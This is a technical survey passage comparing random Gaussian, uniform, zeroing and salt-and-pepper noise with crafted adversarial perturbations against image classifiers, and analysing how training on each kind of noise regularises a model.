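Sutton and colleagues give two examples with noise ten times as long as the crafted perturbation. For a picture of an aeroplane, 4 of 2,000 draws changed the prediction, and for a picture of a cat, 83 did. At these rates, the chance of changing the aeroplane's prediction at least once is 0.2% with one draw, 18% with a hundred and 98% with 2,000. For the cat, it is 4% with one draw and 99% with a hundred. Both images count as failures if a single changed prediction is enough, although the network classifies more than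 95% of their noisy copies correctly.

The number of draws matters just as much in a search for the smallest noise. If the boundary is flat, a random direction reaches it at about √d/z times the length of the shortest crafted perturbation, where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. Directions with a negative z never reach it. Trying more directions makes a large z more likely, with these typical results for CIFAR-10:

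| Random directions tried | Smallest successful noise, as a multiple of the shortest crafted perturbation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37 |
| 100 | 23 |
| 2,000 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 |

Two careful experiments on the same network could therefore report factors of 37 and 16. Each further reduction takes many more draws.

Fixing the noise length gives the share of images whose labels flip, while searching for the smallest noise that flips each label gives a length, usually the one at which half the images flip. With the same number of draws, both methods describe the same curve, which shows the share of flipped images at each noise length. They can disagree if the decision boundary bends back, so that a noise pattern flips the label at one length and restores it at a greater one.

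Noise is a weak attack because each draw ignores the classifier's previous predictions, not because it lacks gradients. The Boundary Attack, which is also part of the package, uses only the predicted class, but it uses each prediction to choose the next trial. Rauber and colleagues report that it finds perturbations as small as those of the best gradient-based attacks.

### 2,000 random draws against one gradient

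Sutton and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They trained a small convolutional network on each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and a collection of German traffic signs. For ImageNet, they used two pretrained networks with 1,000 classes, VGG19 (designed in 2014) and ResNet50 (designed in 2015).

For each correctly classified image, the experiment computed the gradient of the loss once and moved the image along that direction, trying 256 evenly spaced lengths up to an ℓ2 length of 5. The shortest length that changed the prediction was the crafted size for that image. The experiment then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball and scaled them to a fixed multiple of the crafted size. The image counted as flipped if any of the 2,000 changed the prediction.

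The table shows results on test images. The last three columns are shares of only those images for which the gradient search succeeded. For the first three datasets, each figure is the median over pairs of consecutively numbered classes.

| Dataset | Crafted perturbation found | Flipped by noise at 2× | At 5× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
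| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Noise of the same length as the crafted perturbation flipped at most 0.26% of the attackable test images in any pair of CIFAR-10 classes. At ten times that length, it flipped between 4.7% (deer and horses) and 58.8% (dogs and trucks).

The longest noise was ten times the length of the crafted perturbations, which is a lot of noise. The average crafted length ranged from 0.35 to 1.47 across the pairs, so the longest noise corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.06 to 0.27 per value. Sutton and colleagues didn't clip the noisy images before classifying them, so the network had to classify inputs that no image file could contain. In one noisy copy of the cat, a single value changed by 1.83, almost twice the whole range.

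The table probably understates the gap between noise and crafted perturbations. The design favours noise by trying 2,000 noise directions but only one attack direction. An attack with many gradient steps would probably succeed on more images and find shorter perturbations. Because the noise length is a multiple of the perturbation length, the noise would then also be shorter and change the classifier's prediction on fewer images.

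An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and noise of a fixed total length is less likely to change the classification as the number of values grows. The low figures for ImageNet therefore don't mean that its networks resist noise better. If the boundaries were flat, noise on ImageNet would need to be 70 times as long as the crafted perturbation to have the same effect as noise ten times as long on CIFAR-10. At ten times the length, it would almost never succeed on ImageNet. It still flipped 1.4% or 2.5% of the images, so either some boundaries were curved or much shorter crafted perturbations existed.

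### Gaussian and uniform noise

Gaussian and uniform noise of equal ℓ2 length are about equally effective as attacks. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) drew a noise pattern for each ImageNet test image and scaled it up until ResNet50 misclassified the result. They clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1 before measuring the length of the noise. The median length was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise, or typically a change of about 0.10 per value. Two other networks, which they had trained on noise, tolerated much more of it, but for each the two medians were still within 0.3 of each other.

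Gradient-based attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 0.12 reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1%. The median ℓ2 norm of the Gaussian noise was 325 times that limit.

The linear theory predicts this agreement between Gaussian and uniform noise, and it should hold even early in the network. Each filter in ResNet50's first layer adds up 147 weighted values, from 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which is normally enough to hide the difference between the two noises.

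Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *Is Spiking Secure?*, concluded instead that normal (Gaussian) noise is "more powerful" than uniform noise. They tested a spiking network, whose units communicate through discrete pulses, on MNIST digits. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% on clean digits to 48.2% with normal noise and 82.8% with uniform noise, both at a magnitude of 0.15.

But if the magnitude is σ for normal noise and the limit a for uniform noise, normal noise is √3 times as long as uniform noise of the same magnitude. A uniform limit of 0.15 corresponds to a typical change of only 0.087 per value, whether the noise runs from −0.15 to 0.15 or from 0 to 0.15. Normal noise with a magnitude of 0.08 gave an accuracy of 82.7%, almost exactly the figure for uniform noise at 0.15. At higher levels, uniform noise did slightly more damage than normal noise of the same length. With a uniform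 limit of 0.3, or a typical change of 0.17, accuracy was 34.9%, while interpolating between the figures for normal noise gives about 41%.

Matching the noises by their largest change to any pixel value would bias the comparison the other way. On a CIFAR-10 image, uniform noise with a = 0.37 has about the same largest change as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 but about twice the L2 norm, so the uniform noise would look like the stronger attack.

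### Noise with a learned distribution

To find a more damaging distribution, Rusak and colleagues also trained a small network, the noise generator, to turn Gaussian draws into noise that maximizes ResNet50's average loss at a fixed ℓ2 length. Each layer processes every pixel separately and in the same way, so the noise is independent between pixels and has the same distribution at every pixel.

The median length needed for an error fell from 39.0 to 16.2, a factor of 2.4. When Rusak and colleagues trained four new generators from different random starting points, the average was 15.7, so the result didn't depend on a single run. The attacker uses the model's gradients to choose the distribution, but then draws the noise at random from that same distribution for every image. The median length is still 135 times the limit of 0.12 in the gradient-based attacks, so most of the advantage of a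 crafted perturbation comes from coordinating the changes across pixels and fitting them to the image.

Only the variance of zero-mean noise makes much difference to a linear classifier, so it is less obvious why the distribution matters. The learned noise can depart from this rule in three ways. The first layer sums over few inputs, so rare, large changes can avoid being averaged out and trigger its nonlinear units. The generator can also link the three colours within a pixel, for instance by brightening them together. And because the average change need not be zero, the noise can shift the colour or brightness of the whole image. The median lengths alone don't show which of these matters most.

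In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) provide separate evidence that large, rare changes matter. They drew independent noise from the distribution of pixel changes in crafted perturbations, which kept the sizes of the changes but destroyed their spatial pattern. This distribution had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, so very large changes were more common. On ImageNet, the noise changed the predictions of OverFeat, a 2013 convolutional network, more often than Gaussian noise of about the same variance. On MNIST, the two noises had similar effects.

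### Gaussian noise with a crafted mean

Some attacks with Gaussian noise are far more effective, but they don't use the zero-mean noise of the earlier comparisons. In *Network Moments*, Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020) set out to refute the belief that Gaussian noise is too simple to act as an adversary. They derived formulas for the mean and variance of a small network's outputs when its input is Gaussian, and approximated deeper networks with a small one. They could then calculate each class's expected score under a given noise distribution without sampling, and search for a distribution that gave a wrong class the highest expected score.

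The search could set a separate mean for every pixel. In the first MNIST experiment, each mean could shift a pixel by up to 30 brightness levels out of 255 in either direction, while the variance could be at most 2, a standard deviation of 1.4 levels. The attack is therefore mainly a fixed pattern computed from the model, with faint random noise added, and is better described as a crafted perturbation that tolerates a little noise.

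Alfadly and colleagues used a crafted perturbation to attack 70 photographs of faces, ten for each of seven emotions, and tried to make the classifier mistake each emotion for every other. The success rate for a pair of emotions ranged from 60% to 100%, with an average of 91%. The classifier was already weak before the attack, with a test accuracy of 64%.

### Random pixels and chosen pixels

In the crafted counterpart of random zeroing and salt-and-pepper noise, the attacker chooses which values to change. Rauber and colleagues include several such attacks in their package, which differ in what the attacker has to know. One uses the gradient to score every input value and changes the highest-scoring one in each round. Local search needs only the model's class probabilities. It makes extreme changes to individual pixels, alters those that most affect the probability of the correct class,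 and then repeats the search near them. The pointwise attack needs only the predicted class, and Rauber and colleagues call it the most effective attack of that kind for keeping the number of changed values small.

The choice of pixels can matter a lot. Suppose an MNIST digit changes class when five particular pixels turn black. Random zeroing with p = 0.1 hits all five in one draw out of 100,000. Salt-and-pepper noise on a tenth of the pixels must also turn all five black rather than white, so it succeeds in about one draw out of 3.2 million. Even then, the noise changes about 70 other pixels, which may cancel the effect.

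Measured results suggest that crafted perturbations are stronger attacks than random noise, though the results come from different networks and datasets. The ordinary MNIST network that Ford and colleagues tested still recognised most digits with pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels. Alfadly and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a single chosen pixel produced misclassification rates of 70% in extreme cases.

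Alfadly and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, with random positions but chosen values. They picked 4% of the pixels in an MNIST digit at random, or 2% of those in an ImageNet photograph, and optimised the mean change at those positions only. This fooled LeNet and AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, on the few images they tried. By the √(d/m) rule for flat boundaries, the necessary perturbation is about seven times as long when the attacker controls only a random 2% of the values, and five times as long with 4%. The attacks needed large changes. The mean change could reach 75 brightness levels for ImageNet and 550 for MNIST. The MNIST limit is more than twice the whole brightness range, so an attack that reached it would not fit in an ordinary image.

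An attacker can also choose where in the image to add random noise. When Marchisio and colleagues added normal noise to a block of 20 pixels in the corner of each digit image, their spiking network's accuracy hardly changed. It fell clearly when they moved the block to the middle, where the strokes are. An attacker can choose the middle without access to the model, using only a rough idea of what the images look like.

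### The wrong answer and how the network reaches it

With random noise, the attacker has little control over which wrong class results and can only keep drawing noise until the desired class appears, if it ever does. A crafted attack can include the desired class in its objective, as in the experiment with faces. This usually requires a larger change to the input, because the nearest boundary may belong to a different class. Alfadly and colleagues found that they couldn't easily reach every target digit with small changes.

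Confidence in the wrong class depends on where the attack stops. A search for the smallest perturbation, whether noise or crafted, stops just past the boundary, where the correct and wrong classes have almost the same score. An attacker who wants higher confidence can require a minimum probability for the wrong class, an option in the package of Rauber and colleagues. Alfadly and colleagues required the expected score of the target class to exceed all others by a set margin. In a test on 30 faces, a larger margin made the attack succeed more often, while about 90% of the values in the pattern stayed close to zero. Comparing the confidence of noise errors and crafted errors therefore makes sense only if both searches use the same stopping rule.

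Noise also changes the inside of the network in a way that the linear picture misses. Many networks are built from units that output max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Suppose noise gives z a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. By the formula that Alfadly and colleagues use, the average output of the unit is

m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. If m = 0, the clean output is 0, but the average noisy output is 0.40s. If m = −s, the output rises from 0 to 0.08s, and if m = s, it rises from s to 1.08s. Noise with mean zero therefore raises the average output of every unit in the first layer, especially those close to their threshold. Unlike the random ups and downs, this shift doesn't cancel between units with the same sign of influence on the result. It may be one reason why noise causes more errors than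 a flat boundary would allow. A crafted perturbation can raise some units and lower others, depending on which change increases the loss.

Crafted perturbations also differ from random noise in that they can transfer, meaning that an image crafted against one model also fools another. Random noise is generated without using a model, so transfer doesn't apply, and the noise fools a second model only as far as that model is sensitive to it. Tabacof and Valle suggest that crafted images transfer because they lie in fairly large regions of error. A second model with a slightly different boundary would then still misclassify them.

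Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found indirect evidence that perturbations crafted against different models have a common structure. They trained an autoencoder to turn digits crafted against one network back into the originals, then applied it to digits crafted against three other networks. The networks misclassified nearly all of the crafted digits without the autoencoder, but at most 9.2% with it, for every combination of the four networks. The experiment didn't measure how often a digit crafted against one network fools another.

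### What happens when noise is added to a crafted image

Crafted images are less stable than ordinary ones, so random noise can sometimes undo an attack. Gu and Rigazio tested this on a convolutional MNIST network that misclassified all the digits crafted against it. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to the input and every hidden layer, then averaged the predictions over 20 runs. This recovered more than 35% of the crafted digits and slightly lowered accuracy on clean ones. Nearly two thirds of the crafted digits were still misclassified, and they concluded that crafted perturbations are "fairly robust" to Gaussian noise.

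Blurring worked better. A kernel of size 11 reduced the error rate on crafted digits from 100% to 43.8% and raised the error rate on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. For a small network without convolutions, a kernel of size 5 reduced the error rate on crafted digits from 99.9% to 43.5% and raised the error rate on clean digits only from 1.8% to 2.6%. Gu and Rigazio took this as a sign that most of the crafted change is in the fine detail of the image, which blurring removes.

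Tabacof and Valle measured the stability of crafted images more systematically. For each of three classifiers, they made 125 crafted images and added Gaussian noise to these and to the originals, with 100 draws at each noise level. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the crafted change. The originals were much more stable than the crafted images, but moving all the crafted images out of the wrong class took noise considerably stronger than the crafted change. The claim that crafted examples lose their effect in noise is therefore only partly right, since many keep their effect under noise as strong as the crafted change.

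On MNIST, weak noise returned more of the digits with crafted perturbations to the correct class for a linear classifier than for a convolutional network. Under strong noise, more digits remained in the wrong class for the linear classifier than for the convolutional network.

The digits that Gu and Rigazio recovered by averaging suggest that the boundary curves around some crafted images, so that the correct class fills more than half of their surroundings. If the boundary were flat, Gaussian noise would move at most half of the copies of a crafted image back to the correct side, however strong the noise and even if the image lay just beyond the boundary. Averaging many predictions would still favour the wrong class.

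The ImageNet results don't fit a single flat boundary either. In almost every case, an image's 100 noisy copies all kept its label or all changed it. A flat boundary close to the image would usually split the copies between the two classes. For images like these, testing one copy is nearly as informative as testing 100, but the aeroplane image that failed on 4 of 2,000 noisy copies would have passed most tests that used only a few.

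Some crafted perturbations greatly reduce accuracy even though they are too small to be stored reliably in an ordinary image file. In a test with an ℓ∞ limit, Rusak and colleagues allowed each value to change by at most 0.001, and ResNet50's accuracy still fell from 75.2% to 18.1%. That limit is about a quarter of one brightness step in a stored image, so rounding to the usual 256 levels would generally erase the perturbation. An attacker could avoid this by using a slightly larger limit.

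The same applies to added noise, because an attacker who expects it can optimise the average result over many noisy copies. The Gaussian attacks of Alfadly and colleagues do this for weak noise. Repairing the image first can also fail. When Gu and Rigazio attacked their autoencoder and the convolutional network together, the average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038, so the combined system was easier to fool than the original network.

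## What does training on each noise do to a classifier?

When the noise is small, training on noisy inputs has nearly the same effect as training on clean inputs with an added penalty on how steeply the model's output changes with the input. Gaussian noise, uniform noise, random zeroing and adversarial training each correspond to a different penalty.

### Gaussian noise and the gradient penalty

Let δ be the noise added to a clean input x. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss of the noisy copy:

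L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢ + ½ ΣᵢΣⱼ δᵢδⱼ ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The next step is to average over the noise. Gaussian noise has mean zero, so the first-order sum averages to zero. The draws are independent, so δᵢδⱼ averages to zero when i and j differ, and to σ² when they are the same. This leaves

average loss ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

The last sum is the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, and it measures how strongly the loss curves around x. Where the loss curves upward, a noise draw that raises the loss raises it by more than the opposite draw lowers it.

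Curvature is not the same thing as steepness, but for squared error the two are closely linked. If the model has one output f(x) and the loss is (f(x) − y)², then

∂²L/∂xᵢ² = 2(∂f/∂xᵢ)² + 2(f(x) − y) ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The first part is never negative, while the second can have either sign. Bishop showed that the second part drops out at the minimum. With small noise, the best f(x) differs from the average target at x by an amount proportional to σ², so on average the second part adds only a term of order σ⁴. What remains is

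average loss ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ² Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

A penalty on the derivatives of the fitted function is a form of Tikhonov regularization, the term in the title of Bishop's paper. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) also derives a first-derivative penalty for neural networks.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. With two classes and a score z(x), the model gives the first class the probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the penalty becomes

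(σ²/2) · q(1 − q) · Σᵢ (∂z/∂xᵢ)²

The factor q(1 − q) is largest, at ¼, when q = ½, and almost zero when the model is confident. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by flattening the score or by making predictions more confident. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) pointed this out for logistic regression in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*. In logistic regression the score is linear, so the penalty doesn't depend on the labels.

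Because of that independence, the penalty can nearly vanish where the loss is steep. For example, if the score is −5 for an image of the first class, the model is confidently wrong. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is then almost 1 in size, but q(1 − q) is only 0.007. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues from the trace term that Gaussian noise training makes models that combine images and text less vulnerable to small perturbations, including adversarial attacks. The formula alone can't establish this, because a small trace doesn't guarantee a small gradient.

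### When the approximation holds

Bishop's derivation needs small, zero-mean noise that is uncorrelated between inputs. It also assumes a large data set, a model flexible enough to come close to the average target everywhere, and training that reaches the minimum. The average of the errors f(x) − y at each x has to be small, but the individual errors don't. Early in training this average can be large, and the second-derivative term then matters. In networks built from units that output max(z, 0), the score is linear between creases, so this term is zero almost everywhere. However, noise large enough to cross many creases makes the expansion inaccurate.

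For a linear score, "small" refers to σ‖w‖₂, the spread of the noisy scores. Wager and colleagues found that the quadratic formula is generally accurate for logistic regression, but overestimates near q = ½ and underestimates for very confident predictions. For example, at a score of 0 with a spread of 2, the formula predicts that noise raises the average loss by 0.50, but the true increase is 0.37. At a score of 10 with a spread of 5, it predicts 0.0006, but the true increase is about 0.06. About 2% of these noisy copies cross the boundary, where the loss is high, and an expansion around the clean image misses them. Strong noise therefore does penalise confident classifiers whose boundary is too close.

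*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) shows what training with Gaussian noise does to a model with a fixed random first layer. As the number of noisy copies per example grows without limit, training on them becomes equivalent to training on clean data with a changed activation function and a weighted penalty on the squared weights.

### Uniform noise

The same formulas hold for uniform noise, with σ² = a²/3, because the expansion used the Gaussian's zero mean and independent draws but not its bell shape. Training on uniform noise with a = 8/255 should therefore act like training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.018, or about 4.6 brightness steps.

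In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) showed that training a linear model with squared error on any noise with mean zero and a variance that doesn't depend on the data is exactly equivalent to ridge regression, at any noise level. Ridge regression is ordinary regression with a penalty on the squared weights. Their method uses a formula to compute the average loss over all possible corrupted copies of the data instead of drawing samples.

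In other models, the two noises first differ at fourth order. The average of δᵢ⁴ is 3σ⁴ for Gaussian noise and 1.8σ⁴ for uniform noise of equal variance, so the average losses differ by about

0.05σ⁴ Σᵢ ∂⁴L/∂xᵢ⁴

For the exponential loss e^(−yz) with a linear score, the effect of noise can be calculated exactly. Van der Maaten and colleagues showed that Gaussian noise multiplies the expected loss by exp(σ²wᵢ²/2) for each input, and the same calculation for uniform noise on [−a, a] gives a factor of sinh(awᵢ)/(awᵢ). Even if uniform noise on a single input can shift the score by as much as 1, its factor is 1.175, compared with 1.181 for Gaussian noise of the same variance.

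Clipping matters more than the shape of the noise. It makes black pixels lighter by 0.40σ on average with Gaussian noise and by 0.43σ with uniform noise of equal variance, which leaves a first-order term proportional to σ in the average loss. For weak noise, this term can outweigh the gradient penalty, which is proportional to σ². On MNIST, clipped noise trains the model partly on images with lower contrast.

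### Random zeroing

Because zeroing shrinks the average input to (1 − p)x, the expansion works best around that shrunken image. Each value varies around it with a variance of p(1 − p)xᵢ². For squared error, the same steps as before give

average loss ≈ (f((1 − p)x) − y)² + p(1 − p) Σᵢ xᵢ² (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

with the derivatives taken at (1 − p)x. The first term trains the model on a dimmer image than it will see at test time. To avoid this mismatch, Wager and colleagues divide the surviving values by 1 − p. The mean is then x, and the factor in the penalty becomes p/(1 − p), which is four times as large as p(1 − p) at p = 0.5. (For this rescaled noise, van der Maaten and colleagues print a solution with p(1 − p), although their own table of variances gives p/(1 − p).)

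With a small p, fewer values are zeroed, but each of those is still lost completely. The approximation therefore works only if no single input matters much, except in a linear model with squared error, where it is exact. *Loop Dropout* (2026), which applies random switches inside language models that reuse their layers, notes that at p = 0.5 with rescaling, each switch either removes its value or doubles it, so the quadratic penalty describes the objective only locally.

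In a linear model, the zeroing penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared contributions wᵢxᵢ, so for a given score it is smallest when many inputs each contribute a little. Suppose all inputs equal 1 and the score has to be 2. One input with a weight of 2 has a penalty of 4p(1 − p), while a hundred inputs with weights of 0.02 have a total penalty of 0.04p(1 − p). Gaussian noise also favours spreading the score over many inputs, but its penalty depends only on the weights. If an input becomes ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, the score and the zeroing penalty stay the same, while that input's share of the Gaussian penalty falls by a factor of 100.

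Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, describe this difference in terms of the data's variance in each direction. In linear models, Gaussian noise adds the same variance to every direction, while random zeroing tends to make the variances more equal. In their experiments, zeroing gave similar test errors over a wide range of p. But making the variances more equal can do harm, especially in regression with more parameters than examples, where it can introduce a large bias. This bias does less harm in classification, because only the sign of the score has to be right.

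Because of the factor xᵢ², an input that is zero in a given example adds nothing to the penalty for that example, however sensitive the model is to it. This can help when informative inputs are usually zero. Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 informative inputs, each non-zero in 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative inputs that were always active. With 75 training examples, logistic regression trained with zeroing correctly classified 73% of the test examples with a non-zero informative input, compared with 66% for an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Over all test examples, the figures were 55% and 53%.

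For images, the same property means that the weight on a pixel that is black in every training image is never penalised, however large it is. An attacker can exploit that weight by brightening the pixel. Gaussian noise changes black pixels too, so training on it pushes the weight down.

Salt-and-pepper noise does affect black pixels, because it can turn them white. If it replaces a share s of the values, the average change to a value is s(½ − xᵢ), so the expansion keeps a first-order term, s Σᵢ(½ − xᵢ) ∂L/∂xᵢ. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, interpret this term as a penalty on the gradient. However, the term can be negative, since it approximates how the loss changes when the image is made slightly greyer. They bound it from above using the length of the gradient, but lowering the term doesn't necessarily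 shorten the gradient.

Their experiments offer some support for the idea of spreading. After training with occasional epochs of salt-and-pepper noise, ResNet50's gradients covered more of the main object in the example images instead of concentrating on a few pixels, though a handful of images is weak evidence. Its error rate on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 25.8% to 25.1% with salt-and-pepper noise and to 25.5% with Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise worked better for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It lowered the error rate from 20.1% to 19.5%, while salt-and-pepper noise lowered it to 20.0%.

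### The penalty in adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the worst δ instead of the average, so the first-order term no longer cancels. For an FGSM perturbation, the sum becomes

ε Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ| = ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the leading term of the penalty for every ℓp limit on the attack. For an ℓ2 limit, the term is ε‖∇ₓL‖₂. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs halves the penalty's weight.

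The table compares the leading terms for cross-entropy with two classes, where q is the probability of the correct class and g = ∇ₓz is the gradient of the score. The last column applies when the ℓ2 length of g stays fixed as the image grows and the gradient is spread evenly over the values.

| Training | Leading penalty | Effect of halving the noise or attack | Effect of 100 times as many inputs |
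|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | ½σ² q(1 − q)‖g‖₂² | a quarter | none |
| Uniform noise | (a²/6) q(1 − q)‖g‖₂² | a quarter | none |
| Random zeroing, rescaled | ½(p/(1 − p)) q(1 − q) Σxᵢ²gᵢ² | about half, for small p | none |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit | ε(1 − q)‖g‖₁ | half | 10 times as large |

The assumption in the last column is realistic for untrained networks. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit. Individual gradient entries then shrink like 1/√d, and the gradient's ℓ1 norm grows like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a broad class of networks at initialisation, and their experiments showed that the growth persists after training unless the regularisation is strong. They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images. A penalty applied only at the training points, whether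 from noise or attacks, may therefore reduce gradients less on new images.

For logistic regression, the worst case has an exact formula, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to compare adversarial training with a plain penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights. With labels y = ±1, the attacked loss is

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

The norm is inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example with a wide margin, whereas the effect of a plain ℓ1 penalty never fades. For an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer of a maxout network trained on MNIST, a coefficient of 0.0025 was already too large and left the training error above 5%, although adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

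Minimizing ‖g‖₁ and minimizing ‖g‖₂ can favor different classifiers. Suppose one strong input is +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and 100 weak inputs are each +0.2 in the first and −0.2 in the second. A classifier with a weight of 2 on the strong input gives a score of ±2, as does one with a weight of 0.1 on each weak input. The weak-input classifier has a quarter of the Gaussian penalty and a hundredth of the zeroing penalty. Yet FGSM with ε = 0.2 lowers its score from 2 to 0, while the strong-input classifier keeps a score of 1.6. The weak-input classifier is more robust under an ℓ2 limit, because its boundary is at distance 2, compared with 1 for the strong-input classifier. Gaussian noise training thus favors classifiers that are more robust to ℓ2 attacks, but on data like these they are less robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

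### Is zero-mean noise inefficient?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued against training on zero-mean noise because its expected dot product with any fixed vector is zero. Much of the noise therefore has essentially no effect on the model's output, and many draws even lower the loss, making the example easier. They described adversarial training as a search among noisy points for the few that are hard for the model to classify. Their networks trained on noise remained about as vulnerable to FGSM as an ordinary network.

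The argument is correct that the first-order term, g·δ, averages to zero. But the average of (g·δ)² is σ²‖g‖₂², which produces the second-order gradient penalty. Noise training therefore does have a systematic effect.

Take a logistic regression with 100 inputs, b = 0 and weights of +0.2 or −0.2, so that ‖w‖₂ = 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 20. In one image of the first class, 50 pixels are black (0) and 50 are white (1). Of the white pixels, 30 have positive weights and 20 have negative ones, so the score is 6 − 4 = 2. The model gives the correct class a probability of 0.881, and the loss is 0.127. Without clipping, the corruptions have these effects:

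| Change to the image | Average score | Spread of the score | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, a = 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.0007 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.0021 |
| Random zeroing, p = 0.1, not rescaled | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.037 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.0 | none | 0.566 |

The Gaussian noise and the FGSM perturbation both have a typical ℓ2 length of 1, but FGSM raises the loss about 270 times as much. Zeroing seems far more effective than the other two noises, partly because its typical length is larger, at 2.2. About 70% of its effect on the loss comes from dimming the image, and only 0.011 comes from the spread. The leading term for FGSM is ε(1 − q)‖w‖₁ = 0.24, which is less than half of the actual rise in loss because the loss curves upward along the perturbation.

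Half of the Gaussian draws raise this image's score and so lower its loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. A single draw typically changes the loss by 0.024 in either direction, 11 times the average rise. It takes about 130 draws for the average rise to be as large as its standard error. Van der Maaten and colleagues compute the average by formula, which removes the sampling error but leaves the penalty just as small.

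With 10,000 inputs and weights of ±0.02, ‖w‖₂ would still be 2 and the Gaussian penalty would still be 0.0021 for an image with the same score, but FGSM with ε = 0.1 would lower the score by 20 instead of 2.

Stronger noise narrows the gap, but Gaussian noise would need σ ≈ 1.6, more than one and a half times the range from black to white, to raise the average loss of the 100-pixel image as much as FGSM does with ε = 0.1. Noise that strong would hide most of the information the classifier is supposed to learn.

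## Does training on Gaussian or uniform noise protect against crafted attacks?

Training on Gaussian noise usually moves the decision boundary a little farther from clean images, but much less than adversarial training does. Published results for noise training nevertheless range from no protection to 93% robust accuracy, mainly because researchers have used different attacks and different limits on perturbation size.

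### The first control experiment

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adversarial training needs crafted perturbations or whether random ones of the same size would do. As controls, they trained maxout networks on MNIST digits with one of two kinds of noise. The first added +ε or −ε to each pixel at random, so it had the same size as an FGSM perturbation by all four measures and differed only in its signs. The second added uniform noise between −ε and ε. The table shows the results under FGSM, for which they used ε = 0.25 on MNIST.

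| Training | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random ±ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Half clean, half FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The linear theory explains why the noise failed. Random signs match the gradient's signs at only about half of a digit's 784 pixels, and the chance that they match at 60% or more is about one in 100 million. Even a 60% match would shift a linear score with weights of equal size by only a fifth as much as FGSM does.

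FGSM takes a single step, so a stronger attack would probably have raised the 17.9%. Testing at one large ε can also hide a moderate gain. If noise training had doubled the per-pixel change needed to fool the classifier on a typical digit, from 0.05 to 0.10, nearly every digit would still have been misclassified at 0.25.

### Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In 2019, Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain with larger networks and a stronger attack, PGD with 100 steps. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an Inception v3 network on ImageNet. For each training image, they drew σ uniformly between 0 and an upper limit, such as 0.4, and added Gaussian noise of that strength, so the training images ranged from nearly clean to very noisy.

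Noise training made both networks more resistant to small crafted perturbations, but adversarial training worked better on CIFAR-10. Noise training had more effect than adversarial training on the level of noise a network could tolerate, but less on the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison on ImageNet because no robust, adversarially trained ImageNet network was publicly available.

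The gain from noise training may be limited because tolerance to noise doesn't fully carry over to new images. At σ = 0.15, the CIFAR-10 network classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. For comparison, an ordinary network reached 95% on clean test images.

The remaining errors were spread across many images. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network with noise at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the decision boundaries around these images are flat, a misclassified point lies within a distance of 0.31 of each one. FGSM with ε = 8/255 moves an image farther than that, by 1.7.

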